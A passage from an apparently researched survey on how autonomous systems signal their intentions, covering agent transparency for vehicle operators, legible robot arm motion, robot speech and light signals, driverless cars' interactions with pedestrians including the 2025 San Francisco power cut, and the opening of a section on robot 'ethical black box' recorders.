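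Transparency has a less consistent effect on situation awareness than the name of Chen and colleagues' model might suggest. In *The Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human Interaction With An Autonomous Robotic* (2015), people supervising a simulated robot adjusted their trust appropriately when they had more information, but their situation awareness did not improve. Wright and colleagues found little improvement in participants' understanding of what was happening around the convoy.

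A machine's explanations also affect people differently from its record of reliability. *Using fNIRS to Identify Transparency- and Reliability-Sensitive Markers of Trust* describes an experiment by Hussein and colleagues with a simulated swarm of drones. People whose trust came mainly from the swarm's reliability relied on it more, while those whose trust came from its transparency were better at rejecting its mistakes. If this holds elsewhere, transparency is most valuable where the operator can still do something about a mistake.

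Research on other kinds of AI also gives reason for caution. In *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*, Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026) note that explanations do not consistently improve how well people and AI systems perform together. They also warn that a fluent reason can make people more likely to accept a recommendation, even when the system did not base the recommendation on that reason. They describe this as a particular problem with language models.

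The convoy experiments differ from real operations. The participants came from a university, were about 21 on average and had an hour and a half of training. A soldier would know the vehicles better and have more at stake. The pause after each acknowledgement also gave participants time they would not have with a moving convoy. Five people across the two experiments fell asleep and had to leave, which suggests that the laboratory did reproduce the tedium of supervision.

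The agent's error rate probably matters most. It was wrong a third of the time, which often reminded participants to check its plans, but an agent that unreliable would be unlikely to enter service. Wright and colleagues cite earlier research in which people came to trust consistently reliable systems too much. An operator who has accepted two hundred good plans in a row may hardly read the reason for the next one. A plain reason could therefore help less in service than in the laboratory, or its benefit could last longer than expected because it is so quick to read. These experiments were too short to show which.

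### Predicting and redirecting the machine

Most of this research examines whether an operator who understands a recommendation will make the right decision about it. Gary Klein and colleagues, and later Matthew Johnson and colleagues, started from joint activity, in which partners depend on each other's actions. They argue that the operator must be able to anticipate what the machine will do (predictability) and change what it does (directability), as well as read its state and reasons (observability).

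Predictability requires a forecast of how a plan will turn out, but the operator also needs to know what a vehicle will do while she is busy with another one. The convoy followed a simple rule of staying on its route if nobody responded within 15 seconds. Predicting what a vehicle will do is harder when radio contact is lost. Chen and colleagues describe a display that would mark where contact was lost, where the vehicle had been going, where its instructions now send it and where it will go once contact returns. The operator could then direct the other vehicles without waiting to hear from the missing one.

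The convoy task offered almost no directability. A participant who had read that the road was clear could reject the detour, but she could not correct the agent's information. Participants in Mercado and colleagues' study could fall back on a second plan. Their agent went wrong because of facts outside its plan, such as the commander's intent. In such cases, letting the operator enter the missing fact and ask for a new plan would be a more direct and useful remedy than a fuller explanation.

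Chen and colleagues recognise this need, though their three levels do not cover it. They say operators should be able to change an agent's assumptions and compare several solutions by asking "what if". The planner they describe for mixed groups of vehicles also has a set of ready-made plans for common manoeuvres, called "plays". The operator can start a play with a short command, often spoken, and then modify it.

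She may also want to set limits in advance. Mirsky and colleagues point to work on planning for uncrewed aircraft as a model for letting people constrain an agent without specifying every action. The harbour operator could require one aircraft to stay at the gate and leave the rest to the agent. She would then not have to reject one plan after another for the same reason. Mirsky and colleagues note that repeated requests for approval are themselves a burden. But if she forgets to lift the restriction when the gate closes, the agent will go on discarding good plans.

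This kind of control depends on the operator seeing the agent's reasons, as tested in the transparency experiments. An operator who sees only a recommended detour can do little more than accept or reject it. If the display also shows that the agent is avoiding a roadside bomb, she can tell the agent if the bomb has gone.

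## A robot arm whose movement shows what it is reaching for

The operator of several uncrewed vehicles reads an agent's reasons on a screen, but someone working beside a robot arm has less chance to read because she is watching the arm and using her hands. Suppose she and the arm are making tea at the same table. The arm fetches one of two cups, and she gathers the ingredients that go with it. If she can't tell which cup the arm is reaching for until the gripper is almost there, she loses time on every order. Since the arm has to move anyway, designers can choose a path that shows early which cup it is reaching for.

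### Legible and predictable motion

*Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) distinguishes predictable motion from legible motion. Motion is predictable if it matches what an observer who knows the goal would expect, and legible if an observer who does not know the goal can infer it quickly and confidently. Many robot engineers had assumed that predictable motion would also be legible.

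The predictable way to reach for a cup is usually straight towards it. But if two cups stand close together, the straight paths to them are nearly the same at first, and an observer has to wait to see which cup the arm is reaching for. A legible reach bends away from the other cup so that she can rule it out sooner. The word "legible" comes from handwriting. People scrawl in a diary, as their friends would expect, and write more carefully for a stranger.

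Other researchers use such terms more loosely. *Explainable Embodied Agents Through Social Cues* (Wallkötter, Tulli and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 32 papers and found that they used "transparency", "expressivity", "predictability" and several other words for much the same ability. A legible reach is accountable in Garfinkel's sense, because the movement that fetches a cup also shows which cup the arm is reaching for.

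### How an observer infers the goal

To plan a legible path, the software needs a model of the person watching. Dragan and her co-authors assumed that people expect a robot to be efficient. In their model, an observer judges how big a detour the robot would be making if it were heading for each possible goal.

The simplest measure of a path's cost is its length. Suppose the hand started at point S and has reached point Q. For each goal G, the observer adds the cost of the path so far to the cost of the best remaining path, and subtracts the cost of the best path from the start. The result is the detour, and a goal becomes exponentially less probable as its detour grows:

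P(G | path so far) = (1/Z) × P(G) × exp(−[C(S to Q) + V(Q to G) − V(S to G)])

C is the cost of the path so far, and V is the cost of the best path between two points. P(G) is how probable the observer thought the goal was before the arm moved, and Z makes the probabilities add up to one.

A robot's hand starts at (0,0), with cups at (−3,4) and (3,4), each five units away. An observer at first thinks the arm is equally likely to be reaching for either cup. The arm is reaching for the right-hand one. If it moves one unit straight towards that cup, it has made no detour, but a trip to the left-hand cup would now be 0.82 units longer than the direct route from the start. The observer now gives the right-hand cup a probability of 69 per cent.

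If the hand instead moves one unit sideways, to (1,0), the detour is 0.47 units if it is reaching for the right-hand cup and 1.66 units if it is reaching for the left. The difference between the detours has grown, so the probability that it is reaching for the right-hand cup is 77 per cent. The whole path to that cup is 5.47 units long, about 9 per cent longer than the direct path of 5 units.

| Distance moved so far | Probability of the right-hand cup, moving straight to it | Probability, moving sideways | Whole path if the hand turns to the cup after moving sideways |
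|---|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 69% | 77% | 5.47 units |
| 2 units | 86% | 91% | 6.12 units |
| 3 units | 96% | 96% | 7.00 units |

The sideways movement helps only at the beginning. After three units the observer is equally sure with or without it, and the detour has made the path 40 per cent longer.

The legibility score therefore gives more weight to early moments. It is a weighted average, over the whole movement, of the probability that the observer gives to the true goal:

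legibility = ∫ P(true goal | path up to time t) f(t) dt ÷ ∫ f(t) dt

One choice for the weight f(t) is the time remaining. In a five-second reach, the observer's confidence after one second then counts four times as much as her confidence after four. The planning program starts with the predictable path and repeatedly adjusts it to raise the score, which makes the path swing away from the other cup. Animators also exaggerate movements to make intentions clear, but nobody had programmed the robot to exaggerate. Dragan's doctoral thesis, *Legible Robot Motion Planning* (2015), extended the same mathematics to deception.

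### Tests on video

In *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2014) report an online experiment with 432 people. They made videos of a moving dot, a two-armed robot called HERB and a person, each reaching for one of two objects that stood close together. They cropped out the person's head so that viewers could not see where the person was looking.

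Some participants stopped the video as soon as they thought they knew the goal. The researchers combined speed and correctness into one score, on which random guessing would have averaged 2.5. People averaged 6.75 with the legible paths and 5.73 with the predictable ones, a statistically significant but small effect.

Other participants drew the path they expected and then rated how well the video matched it. The predictable path matched their drawings better for the dot and the human, but not for HERB. The researchers asked five more people how they thought HERB would reach, and got five different answers. One expected it to move a single joint at a time. Another thought its hand was so big that it would have to avoid knocking over the other object, and a third expected it to grasp the bottle from above.

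The model works only if the software uses roughly the same idea of efficiency as the observer, which is a serious difficulty. The two secretaries in Suchman's example could rely on their shared knowledge of office life, but people watching HERB for the first time had to guess what its joints could do.

A second experiment tested how far the arm should exaggerate its movement. Dragan and Srinivasa penalised speed, but the legibility score could still keep rising however far the path swung out. They therefore capped the penalty, and tested caps from 10 to 320 as well as the plain predictable path. Among 297 people watching the dot, legibility rose as the cap increased to 40, then levelled off.

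The levelling off hid some confusion. In a follow-up, 90 people saw only the first half of a path and guessed the goal. They guessed better and more confidently with a ceiling of 40 than with either the predictable path or a ceiling of 320. People who saw the most exaggerated path were also more likely to think the dot was going for neither object. The ceiling prevents such movements, but designers have to find the right value by testing it on people, because the model does not account for observers who decide that the arm is going for neither object.

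### Making tea with the arm

In *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration*, Dragan, Bauman and colleagues (2015) tested the idea with people who had to act on the robot's movements. Eighteen participants filled tea orders with a two-armed robot. The robot reached for one of four coloured cups, and the participant collected the matching ingredients from colour-coded bins.

Each participant worked with three kinds of motion: predictable, legible and "functional". Functional motion reaches the cup without hitting anything but may twist about on the way. The researchers told participants only that these were different programs. They generated several functional paths and chose the least legible, so the study tested a worst case of functional motion.

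Each round had four orders. The third was the main test, because the robot was reaching for one of two cups that stood close together and far from it. Participants identified the right cup 33 per cent sooner with legible motion than with predictable motion, and 17 of the 18 were faster. On the first order, with the cups well apart, the two kinds of motion worked equally well.

The time to complete the whole order did not fall significantly. Some people identified the cup early but hesitated and looked back at the robot to check. The study design also favored legible motion, because all the movements took the same time even though the legible path was longer than the direct one. An arm already moving at its top speed would take longer on the legible path, which could cancel out a small gain.

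Twelve of the 18 preferred the legible motion. They also tended to rate it as closer to what they would have expected, and some called the more direct, predictable motion inefficient. Sixteen other people imagined the motion they expected, then watched videos of both without having to work out the goal. About 70 per cent of their choices favoured the predictable motion. The people who made tea apparently came to see whichever motion had helped them as the natural one.

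People found reasons for the functional motion too. One said the robot "tricked me", and another said it seemed to be searching before it chose a cup. The motion's twists came from a program that samples positions at random, yet a couple of participants rated this program the most intelligent of the three. An impression that a robot is thoughtful is therefore weak evidence of whether people can work with it, and the time they take to identify the cup is better evidence.

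### What the observer sees and has in mind

The worked example assumes that the observer sees the whole table from above. Someone facing the arm sees sideways movement well but judges depth poorly, and a teapot may hide part of the reach. In *Viewpoint-Based Legibility Optimization*, Nikolaidis, Dragan and Srinivasa (2016) made the planner account for both problems. In large user studies, the resulting movements were significantly more legible than movements planned for an observer who could see everything. *Legible Robot Pointing* applies the same idea to gestures, and the benefit there also varied with the viewpoint.

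Fitting a movement to one person's view is a form of recipient design, but it may make the movement less clear to other people. Taylor, Mamantov and Admoni planned routes for robot waiters so that a particular customer would see the part of the route that showed where the robot was going, and tested the routes by showing first-person videos to 300 people. The planner in *Legibot* (2024) similarly adjusts a service robot's route to keep the robot visible to the person it is serving. Faria, Melo and Paiva (2021) instead developed movements meant to be clear to several people at once. Sometimes a movement can't be made much clearer. If three cups stand in a row, the most legible path to the middle one is straight, because a bend either way would suggest one of its neighbours.

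The observer may also have in mind a goal that the software does not include. Suppose there is a sugar bowl at (5,0), but the robot's list of goals contains only the two cups. A sideways movement heads directly towards the bowl. If the observer thinks all three objects equally likely at first, the formula gives the bowl 55 per cent and the right-hand cup only 34 per cent after one unit of sideways movement. One unit of straight movement would have given the cup 48 per cent, so the exaggeration meant to help the observer would have misled her.

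It is sometimes more useful for a robot's movement to show its route than its destination. Someone walking towards a robot in a corridor can see that it is heading for the other end, but wants to know on which side it will pass. In *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion*, Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis (2026) had 45 people walk back and forth along a hallway while a wheeled robot came the other way. People walked more smoothly when the robot's movement made clear its passing side rather than its destination, particularly if the robot updated its choice of side as they moved. The walkers also found this robot more competent and less demanding.

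In a second study, also with 45 people, legible motion still helped participants walk smoothly when they were distracted, though their ratings did not consistently reflect this. Goyal and his co-authors model inattention by dividing the cost in the formula by a number that grows as people pay less attention. If that number doubles in the tea example, the observer's confidence after a sideways movement drops from 77 per cent to 64.

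### When the arm has to guess the goal

Some robot arms help people with motor impairments pick things up. The user steers with a joystick, and the software infers which object she wants and helps her reach it. If a tissue and a cup are close together, she cannot tell from a direct movement which one the software has chosen, so she has to keep steering in case it is wrong.

In *Legible Shared Autonomy*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) used legible motion to show the user which object their program had inferred she wanted. At each moment, the program compares how likely she would be to make a given movement if she wanted that object with how likely she would be to make it if she wanted the closest alternative. It favours movements that are much more likely for the inferred object, as long as they also bring the hand nearer to it.

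Liu and colleagues first tested this in a simulation with 20 people, stopping each trial halfway. With ordinary assistance, participants correctly named the object the software had inferred in 54 per cent of trials, hardly better than a coin toss. They were right in 96 per cent of trials with medium legibility and 99 per cent with high legibility. But some found the high level too assertive, and participants on average rated the collaboration no better at that level than at the medium one.

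Another 15 people used a real arm to reach for one of two boxes eight centimetres apart. Legible motion reduced their joystick input by 27 per cent but lengthened the average reach from 9.9 to 11.1 seconds. This delay could not appear in the tea experiment, which gave every movement the same duration. The extra second is probably worth it for someone who finds a joystick tiring.

These experiments did not test what happens when the software is confident and wrong. Legible motion should let the user notice the mistake sooner. But the software reduces her share of control from 60 per cent to as little as 20 as it becomes more confident and the hand gets closer to the object. She might then see that the arm was going for the cup but struggle to turn it towards the tissue.

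### Speech, lights and gaze

A robot can also signal what it is about to do. In *Do Robots Need Body Language?* (2026), Cohen, Bharath and colleagues showed 210 people short videos of Spot, a four-legged robot, and asked them what it would do next.

| Signal | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| None | 14% |
| Body movement, such as leaning or crouching | 44% |
| Lights | 58% |
| Speech | 82% |
| Text on a display | 88% |

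Words worked much better than body movement, and adding a second signal that agreed with them did not improve accuracy. Body movement made people more accurate but slightly less confident than no signal. The comparison does not show how well legible motion would do against speech, because the researchers chose the postures by hand and did not optimise them. The videos also showed the display enlarged and had no traffic noise to drown out the voice.

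Robot signals are harder to interpret in real settings. Schreiter, Rüppel and colleagues (2026), in *Legible and Intuitive Multi-modal Robot State and Intent Communication*, ran nearly the same test online and in a Munich museum. Their wheeled robot signalled either with a strip of lights or through a small humanoid robot riding on top, which spoke, turned its head and pointed. People interpreted 65 per cent of the messages correctly online but only 35 per cent in the museum, and accuracy fell most for the lights.

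Across both settings, 77 per cent of participants recognised the signal for a turn when the humanoid announced it, compared with 33 per cent when a yellow light swept along the strip. The convention of car indicators did not transfer well to a robot indoors. Flashing red lights worked much better as a sign of an error. 77 per cent recognised them, though 91 per cent recognised the humanoid's error signal. Schreiter and colleagues suggest using simple lights to show the robot's status and richer signals to show where it is about to go.

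A robot with a head can look at what its arm is about to pick up, as people often do, but robots' gaze does not reliably direct people's attention as human gaze does. According to *Analysis of Mutual and Referential Human and Robot Gazes* (2026), it does so only after the robot and the person have made eye contact. *Age-Related Differences in the Perception of Eye-Gaze from a Social Robot* (2026) describes mixed results from earlier studies in which a robot looked at the object it meant. In one, the task took longer, and in another the gaze made no difference. Gaze may help more with difficult tasks than simple ones.

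A voice saying "blue cup" would probably be clearer than any curve in the arm's path, provided that the person can hear it and the two cups differ in colour. But she would have to listen to it for every order. A designer who uses both signals has to make sure that they agree. When Spot's signals conflicted, people were no less confident than when it gave none, and trusted it only slightly less. Someone who hears "blue cup" while the arm swings towards the red one may therefore follow one signal and start on the wrong ingredients without noticing the conflict.

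## Driverless cars among other road users

A cyclist who meets a driverless car at a junction hasn't agreed to work with it, unlike people who make tea with a robot arm and know roughly how the arm moves after a few orders. She has a second or two to judge what the car will do, and a wrong guess could injure her. Passengers can look at a screen inside the car, but she has to rely on what she sees from the road.

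### How people settle who goes first

Many American junctions have a stop sign on every approach. Drivers are supposed to cross in the order they arrived, and if that leaves a conflict, the car on the right goes first. Vinkhuyzen and Cefkin were social scientists at Nissan, whose engineers had asked them for models of how road users behave. In *Developing Socially Acceptable Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), they found that people often cross out of turn without annoying anyone. In a practice they call piggybacking, a driver goes early because another car is already blocking the person whose turn it is. Pedestrians also piggyback on other pedestrians, and cars piggyback on slower bicycles.

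When it is unclear who should go first, people negotiate. In one of the Nissan examples, a woman at a junction holds her companion back and waves a driver on. The driver waves back, and the two pedestrians cross.

Road users negotiate mostly through the movement of their vehicles. Barry Brown, who studies how people interact with computers, has spent years filming traffic. His *Driverless cars can cause chaos on roads* (2024) lists five elements that road users combine: gaps, speed, position, indicating and stopping. A driver who slows early and leaves a gap is offering it to someone, who accepts by pulling out. A driver who creeps over the line is asking to go next. These movements are all accountable in Garfinkel's sense.

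Drivers also have to understand pedestrians. Vinkhuyzen and Cefkin describe two women who step into the road and stop. One points, and the other looks where she is pointing. A waiting driver evidently realises that they are working out where to go, and drives on. This would be difficult for software that tracks them as two separate people, because the clue is that they are together. In another example, a woman who strides into the road from behind a parked car looks like a hazard until it becomes clear that she is walking round to the driver's door.

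### Stopping without giving way

Brown, Mathias Broth and Erik Vinkhuyzen looked for cases where this negotiation fails when one of the cars is driving itself. The University of Copenhagen's *Self-driving cars lack social intelligence in traffic* (2023) describes their study, *The Halting Problem*. They collected 18 hours of footage from 70 YouTube videos, which enthusiasts had filmed while testing the cars. The cars were Waymos and Teslas, according to Inside Autonomous Vehicles' *Self-driving vehicles fall short on understanding social interactions* (2023). The researchers examined short sequences closely, much as Suchman had done with her films of the photocopier.

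In one video, a family of four stands at the kerb of a residential street with no pedestrian crossing. A driverless car approaches and slows down. The two adults wave it on, but it stops beside them and stays there for 11 seconds. Then the family starts to cross, the car starts to move, and they jump back onto the pavement. Someone in the back seat winds down the window and shouts, "Sorry, self-driving car!"

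The family's actions make sense as responses to a polite driver. A driver who slowed down would be offering them the road, and they declined by waving. A driver who then stopped and waited for 11 seconds would be insisting, so they accepted. The software was probably doing something much simpler, such as stopping because people were close to the road and moving off once they had stood still for long enough. Most drivers would have driven on after the wave, but it apparently had no effect on the car.

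Junctions with four stop signs cause similar confusion. Stockholm University's *Timing challenge for self-driving cars* (2026) describes a driverless car that stops at the junction and takes a very long time to move again. A human driver may reasonably conclude that the car is giving way. If she pulls out just as the car does, and the car stops again, she is even less sure whose turn it is. Brown, Pelikan and Broth (2026), in *Walking with Robots*, found a related problem in six hours of video of cleaning robots at an airport. When a robot stopped suddenly, people near it stopped too, and nobody knew whether to go or wait.

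When a driverless car stops, other people look for a reason, because drivers usually have one. They interpret the stopped car much as the caller in Schegloff's example interprets silence. Hannah Pelikan, who films driverless shuttle buses, told Stockholm University that human interaction has no "time-out mode". Engineers still tend to treat stopping as the safe choice when the software is uncertain, and a stationary car is less likely to run someone over.

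The YouTube videos show how these misunderstandings develop but not how common they are, because enthusiasts may be more likely to post a drive on which something odd happened. The software has also changed since. Brown reports that the cars most often responded to unusual situations by stopping, and that they also stopped in very ordinary ones, such as when another driver was slow to enter a junction or a traffic cone was slightly out of place.

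More recent driverless cars can still be baffling. Everyday Sociology Blog's *Driving While Human* (2026) describes a driver who came up behind a Waymo driverless taxi stopped on a residential street. Nobody was getting in or out, and the light on its roof did not indicate a stop. Then it reversed towards her. She held down her horn and reversed out of its way. The Waymo stopped, then backed towards her again. She could not tell whether the horn had made any difference, which she needed to know to decide whether to use it again or just get further away.

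Driverless cars can also misread pedestrians. Geoffrey Fowler of the Washington Post recorded more than a dozen occasions when Waymos drove past as he tried to use a marked crossing near his home. According to *Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians* (Ionescu, 2024), he would step onto the crossing, look at the car and wait to see whether it would stop. Someone who steps out and waits can look as if he is letting the car go first. This may explain some of the failures to stop, but it would not excuse them, because a driver who is unsure about a person already on a crossing should stop.

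### Experiments with a hidden driver

In *Ghost Driver*, Rothenbücher, Li and colleagues (2016) wanted to know whether pedestrians would miss seeing a driver's face, so they disguised a driver as a car seat. He sat inside a frame of wire mesh and papier-mâché with an ordinary seat cover over it, looked out through black see-through fabric, and steered with the bottom of the wheel. Fake sensors and stickers reading "Stanford Autonomous Car" made the car look autonomous.

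The main site was the exit of a campus car park, where cars had to give way to people on the pavement. A coordinator watched for pedestrians and radioed their speed and direction to the driver, so that he would arrive just as they were about to cross. On the first day he drove cautiously. On the second day he approached faster, braked later, stopped briefly, and then moved forward again as the pedestrian was about to step out. The researchers meant this to imitate a car with unreliable pedestrian detection.

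Sixty-seven people took part, including cyclists at a nearby traffic circle. Pedestrians said they had seen no driver, but they dealt with the car smoothly except when it moved into the crossing in front of them. The same movement made the family in the YouTube video go back to the pavement.

Other studies are harder to reconcile with this. *Eye Contact Between Pedestrians and Drivers* (2019) compares the Stanford result with an experiment that put a dummy steering wheel in front of the passenger seat. It reports that many pedestrians said they would not cross in front of a driverless car, because nobody had confirmed seeing them, but that most were willing to cross if the apparent driver made eye contact. The difference may lie partly in what the researchers measured, since people who say they would not cross may still do so when they are in a hurry and the car has visibly stopped.

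In the field study for *The Case for Implicit External Human-Machine Interfaces for Autonomous Vehicles*, Moore and colleagues (2019) hid a car's driver so that the car appeared driverless. Everyone crossed without any special signal from the car, and some never noticed that the driver seemed to be missing. Moore and colleagues argued that the car's movement may be enough of a signal in routine encounters.

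Crossing is an imperfect measure of understanding, though. *Hacking Nonverbal Communication Between Pedestrians and Vehicles in Virtual Reality* (2019) points out that most of the Stanford pedestrians crossed even after the car had lurched at them. They may have understood what it was doing, or just decided to risk it.

The larger problem with these experiments is that a person drove every car. Pedestrians could not see the driver's face, but he could see them, knew what they were likely to do, and timed his braking as drivers do. The experiments are good evidence that people can manage without eye contact when a car moves as a competent person would drive it. They are much weaker evidence about a car whose software makes it stop for 11 seconds and then set off just as someone steps into the road.

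### Lights, faces and the word "walk"

Vinkhuyzen and Cefkin hoped at first that a strip of lights on a car could replace waves and glances. They tried the idea on a remote-controlled toy car, which they drove among colleagues. For a real exchange, the software would have had to follow what people were doing and adjust its signals from moment to moment, which was far beyond it at the time. So they settled for a strip that displayed what the car was about to do. Nissan put this "Intention Indicator" on a concept car in 2015, along with a text display and a signal confirming that the car had detected a pedestrian or cyclist.

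Researchers have tested many displays that signal to pedestrians whether a driverless car will give way, mostly in virtual reality. *A Review of Virtual Reality Studies on Autonomous Vehicle–Pedestrian Interaction* (2024) reports that these displays helped people decide more quickly and start crossing sooner. The review also describes two risks. If cars in an experiment always stop, people may learn to step out without checking. A signal that the car will not give way may also confuse people more than no signal would, so one of the reviewed studies recommends signalling only when it is safe to cross.

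Pedestrians have little time to interpret a signal on an approaching car. In *Not all explicit cues help communicate* (2024), a simulated car approached at 50 kilometres an hour from 80 metres away. After three seconds, when the car was 39 metres away, a flashing icon could appear on it, either a pedestrian symbol if the car was going to yield or an automated-vehicle symbol if it was not. A car that did not slow down would reach the pedestrian in less than three more seconds. The pedestrian had to notice the icon, remember what it meant and decide what to do. A driver who brakes early gives pedestrians much the same information without requiring them to learn a symbol.

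Field tests are rarer and have their own weaknesses. In one hidden-driver study, a display and slow driving made people more willing to cross, but *Pedestrian and Passenger Interaction with Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), which cites the study, notes that nobody actually crossed in front of the car.

*On face value* (Large, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) tested displays on a car with a hidden driver on a British road. The researchers filmed 520 pedestrians and got survey answers from 64. One display showed a human face, another a simple picture of a car, and a third an abstract pattern that only hinted at human features. People found the face and the car picture clearest and trusted them most, while the abstract pattern did worst. Many pedestrians wanted driverless cars to have signals but said they still relied on the car's movement to decide when to cross. The face also attracted the longest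 looks, which has a drawback because someone studying a face on one car is not watching the next lane.

Deciding what a display should tell people is as difficult as deciding how it should look. It could tell a pedestrian to walk, or it could tell her that the car is stopping. An instruction to walk is easier to act on, but it implies that crossing is safe, which depends on things the car does not control. A van may be overtaking on the far side, or a cyclist may be coming up along the kerb. If a pedestrian obeys the sign and the van hits her, the company that programmed the sign will have to account for the instruction. Because everyone on the street can see the same sign, she may also not be the person the software detected.

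Britain's Highway Code tells drivers not to invite pedestrians across a zebra crossing by waving, flashing their lights or using the horn. Large and colleagues find a general consensus that automated cars should likewise describe their own behaviour and leave the decision to the pedestrian. If a car signals "Stopping", its software can make that true by keeping the brakes on.

Pelikan and Jung played sounds from driverless shuttle buses that kept braking unnecessarily when people came close. Long jingles drew attention to the bus and invited people to respond to it, while short repeated beeps and bells could get them to move aside. Such a beep is an instruction, as a "walk" message is, but it is much safer to follow.

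### Lamps that show who is driving

Some automated cars have a person in the driver's seat who is not driving. *To Walk or Not to Walk* (2017) describes an experiment in which Lagström and Lundgren showed people photographs of someone in that seat, looking at the camera in one and apparently asleep in another. The paper reports their concern that pedestrians who saw a person reading or sleeping might conclude that the car was not about to move.

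Marker lamps that light up when the automated system is driving are meant to prevent this. SAE International, which writes standards for the car industry, recommends a blue-green colour that ordinary car lights do not use. In December 2023 Mercedes-Benz announced that Nevada had approved turquoise lamps on its production cars from the 2026 model year, and that California had allowed them on test cars for two years.

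These approvals covered one manufacturer in two states, so few pedestrians will have learned what the lamp's colour means. The lamp lets a police officer see why the person at the wheel is watching a film, but it doesn't show pedestrians whether the car will stop. It could also change how people treat the car. Large and colleagues cite hidden-driver studies in which some pedestrians were aggressive towards the vehicle or played with it to test its sensors.

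### The San Francisco power cut

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco left about 130,000 customers without electricity and put out traffic lights across a large part of the city. *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) describes videos of driverless taxis standing in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

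In *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), Waymo explained what had happened. Its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send remote staff a request for confirmation before crossing. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when it had fewer cars, and they had worked during smaller power cuts. This time so many cars sent requests at once that a backlog built up, and some cars waited in traffic for an answer.

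Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) adds that the power cut knocked out cellular networks, and warns that cars could lose contact with the people who help them. In its statement, Waymo blames the backlog and does not mention the networks. The company says its cars successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but does not say how many stalled or for how long, so the failure rate is unknown.

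People on the street could see that the car had stopped with its hazard lights flashing, but not why it had stopped. Hazard lights can mean that a car has broken down, that a passenger is getting out, or that there is danger ahead. A driver behind the taxi could not tell whether it would move in five seconds or stay for an hour, so she did not know whether to wait or pull into the oncoming lane to pass it. Someone about to walk in front of the taxi had a worse problem, because it might set off as soon as a remote employee answered its request, and she would have had no warning that the answer was coming.

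A human driver stuck at the same lights could have waved people past or wound down the window to talk. This kind of communication had also been missing in smaller incidents. Fortune's *Waymo and Cruise ditched safety drivers* (2023) quotes a message about six cars from Cruise, then a rival company, that stopped at a San Francisco junction for 20 minutes while people around them did not know what to do. In December 2025, InsideEVs described three Waymos that blocked a steep, narrow street after two of them touched, and gave no signal of what would happen next.

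Waymo suspended its service during the power cut and had its cars pull over before returning them to their depots in groups. It then promised to give the cars information about power cuts, so that they would cross dark junctions more decisively, and to revise its emergency plans. It also said it would update its training for emergency crews, which more than 25,000 people had already taken. These measures should make stalls rarer, but none would help an ordinary driver work out why the car in front has stopped.

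The incident also raised the question of what an automated car should do when it cannot continue. Engineers use the term "minimal risk condition" for the state it should reach, such as being parked at the roadside. A legal scholar writing for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society wants the standard to set a minimum for this state. Before the power cut, he had written that a car that pauses in a live lane, where a human driver would not, should arguably count as still depending on a person to take over. On that view, a remote employee who has not yet answered is part of the driving system, and the company should plan for days when she has a thousand requests.

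### More assertive cars and new rules

By the time of the power cut, Waymo had already made its cars, once known for extreme caution, less hesitant. The Wall Street Journal's *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025) describes two of them changing lanes together in a tunnel, which surprised a driver behind them who had never seen anyone do that there.

Waymo describes its cars' new driving style as "confidently assertive". Pixel Envy's *Waymo Data Indicates Dramatic Safety Improvements Over Human Drivers* calls this a move in entirely the wrong direction. The writer suspects that the cars have been so safe in large part because they are cautious and deferential, and he wants them to obey the law exactly, including the order of crossing at a four-way stop. He thinks one company should not develop its own interpretation of traffic law.

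The objection applies strongly to breaking rules but less to moving promptly. Brown's research suggests that a car that sets off promptly when its turn comes is easier to understand than one that hesitates, and it can do this legally. Piggybacking is a harder case. Nissan's engineers were keen to program it, partly because the software already tracked the queue, and people accept it from one another. But a driver who sees another person piggyback can usually guess what that person has noticed. With a driverless car, she would have to trust that the software had detected the same gap and that the car would stop if she took her turn after all.

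Some traffic rules leave no room for negotiation. In October 2025, American safety regulators opened an investigation after a Waymo drove around a stopped school bus in Atlanta, and in December the company recalled its software to correct the fault. A driverless car has no driver to ticket, so a California law that took effect in July 2026 lets police issue a notice to the manufacturer when such a car breaks a traffic rule. This makes the company more accountable, but the notice and the data a car records for a later inquiry both come too late to help a person trying to cross the road.

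The same law requires manufacturers to provide a telephone line for emergency services, and equipment that lets officials beside a car talk to a remote operator. A firefighter can therefore ask why a taxi has stalled. The driver stuck behind it has no such right, and extending the right to everyone might create a backlog of requests.

### Whether movement is enough

While a driverless car is moving, there is a good case for relying on its movement to show pedestrians what it will do. Pedestrians already know how to interpret movement, whatever language they speak, and they still use it when a display is available. It also reaches several people at once without singling anyone out. But engineers have to design the movement to be clear to pedestrians. The driverless-car company Motional notes that a car programmed to save time may brake over a shorter distance than a human driver would, which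 can confuse people watching it. Braking earlier than necessary lets a pedestrian see sooner that the car will stop, much as a robot arm's curved reach shows sooner which cup it is going for. This need not add much delay, since the virtual-reality review suggests that a car that slows early may be able to speed up again without stopping.

People cannot tell from movement what a stationary car will do next. A car that is giving way looks the same as one that is waiting for a remote employee or has broken down, and stationary cars caused most of the trouble in San Francisco. An explicit signal would be most useful here, perhaps one showing that the car is waiting for instructions and will not move for the next ten seconds. The software would then have to hold the car still for ten seconds even if the instructions came sooner, because a driver pulling round it would be relying on the signal.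 Dourish wanted computer software to have this connection between an account and the behaviour it describes. The tests described here concentrated on approaching cars, so it remains a guess that people would read such a signal in time and believe it.

Neither kind of signal would have been enough for the family at the kerb. They had understood the car's first movement and waved it on. A display reading "I have seen you" would have been true in a sense, since the car had stopped for them, but it would have encouraged them to step out. The car needed to recognise the wave and drive on.

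## A care robot with a recorder for accident investigators

Accident investigators need to know what a machine was doing, even if nobody was watching it at the time. In 2017 Alan Winfield, a roboticist in Bristol, and Marina Jirotka, a computer scientist at Oxford, proposed that every robot should carry something like an aircraft's flight recorder. They called it an ethical black box because, they argued, it would be unethical not to have one.

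They were thinking mainly of social robots, which work among people in places such as homes and hospitals. Most factory robots stand inside safety cages and have trained operators, whereas a care robot may work in a kitchen alongside a frail person who has had hardly any training.

### What the recorder would store

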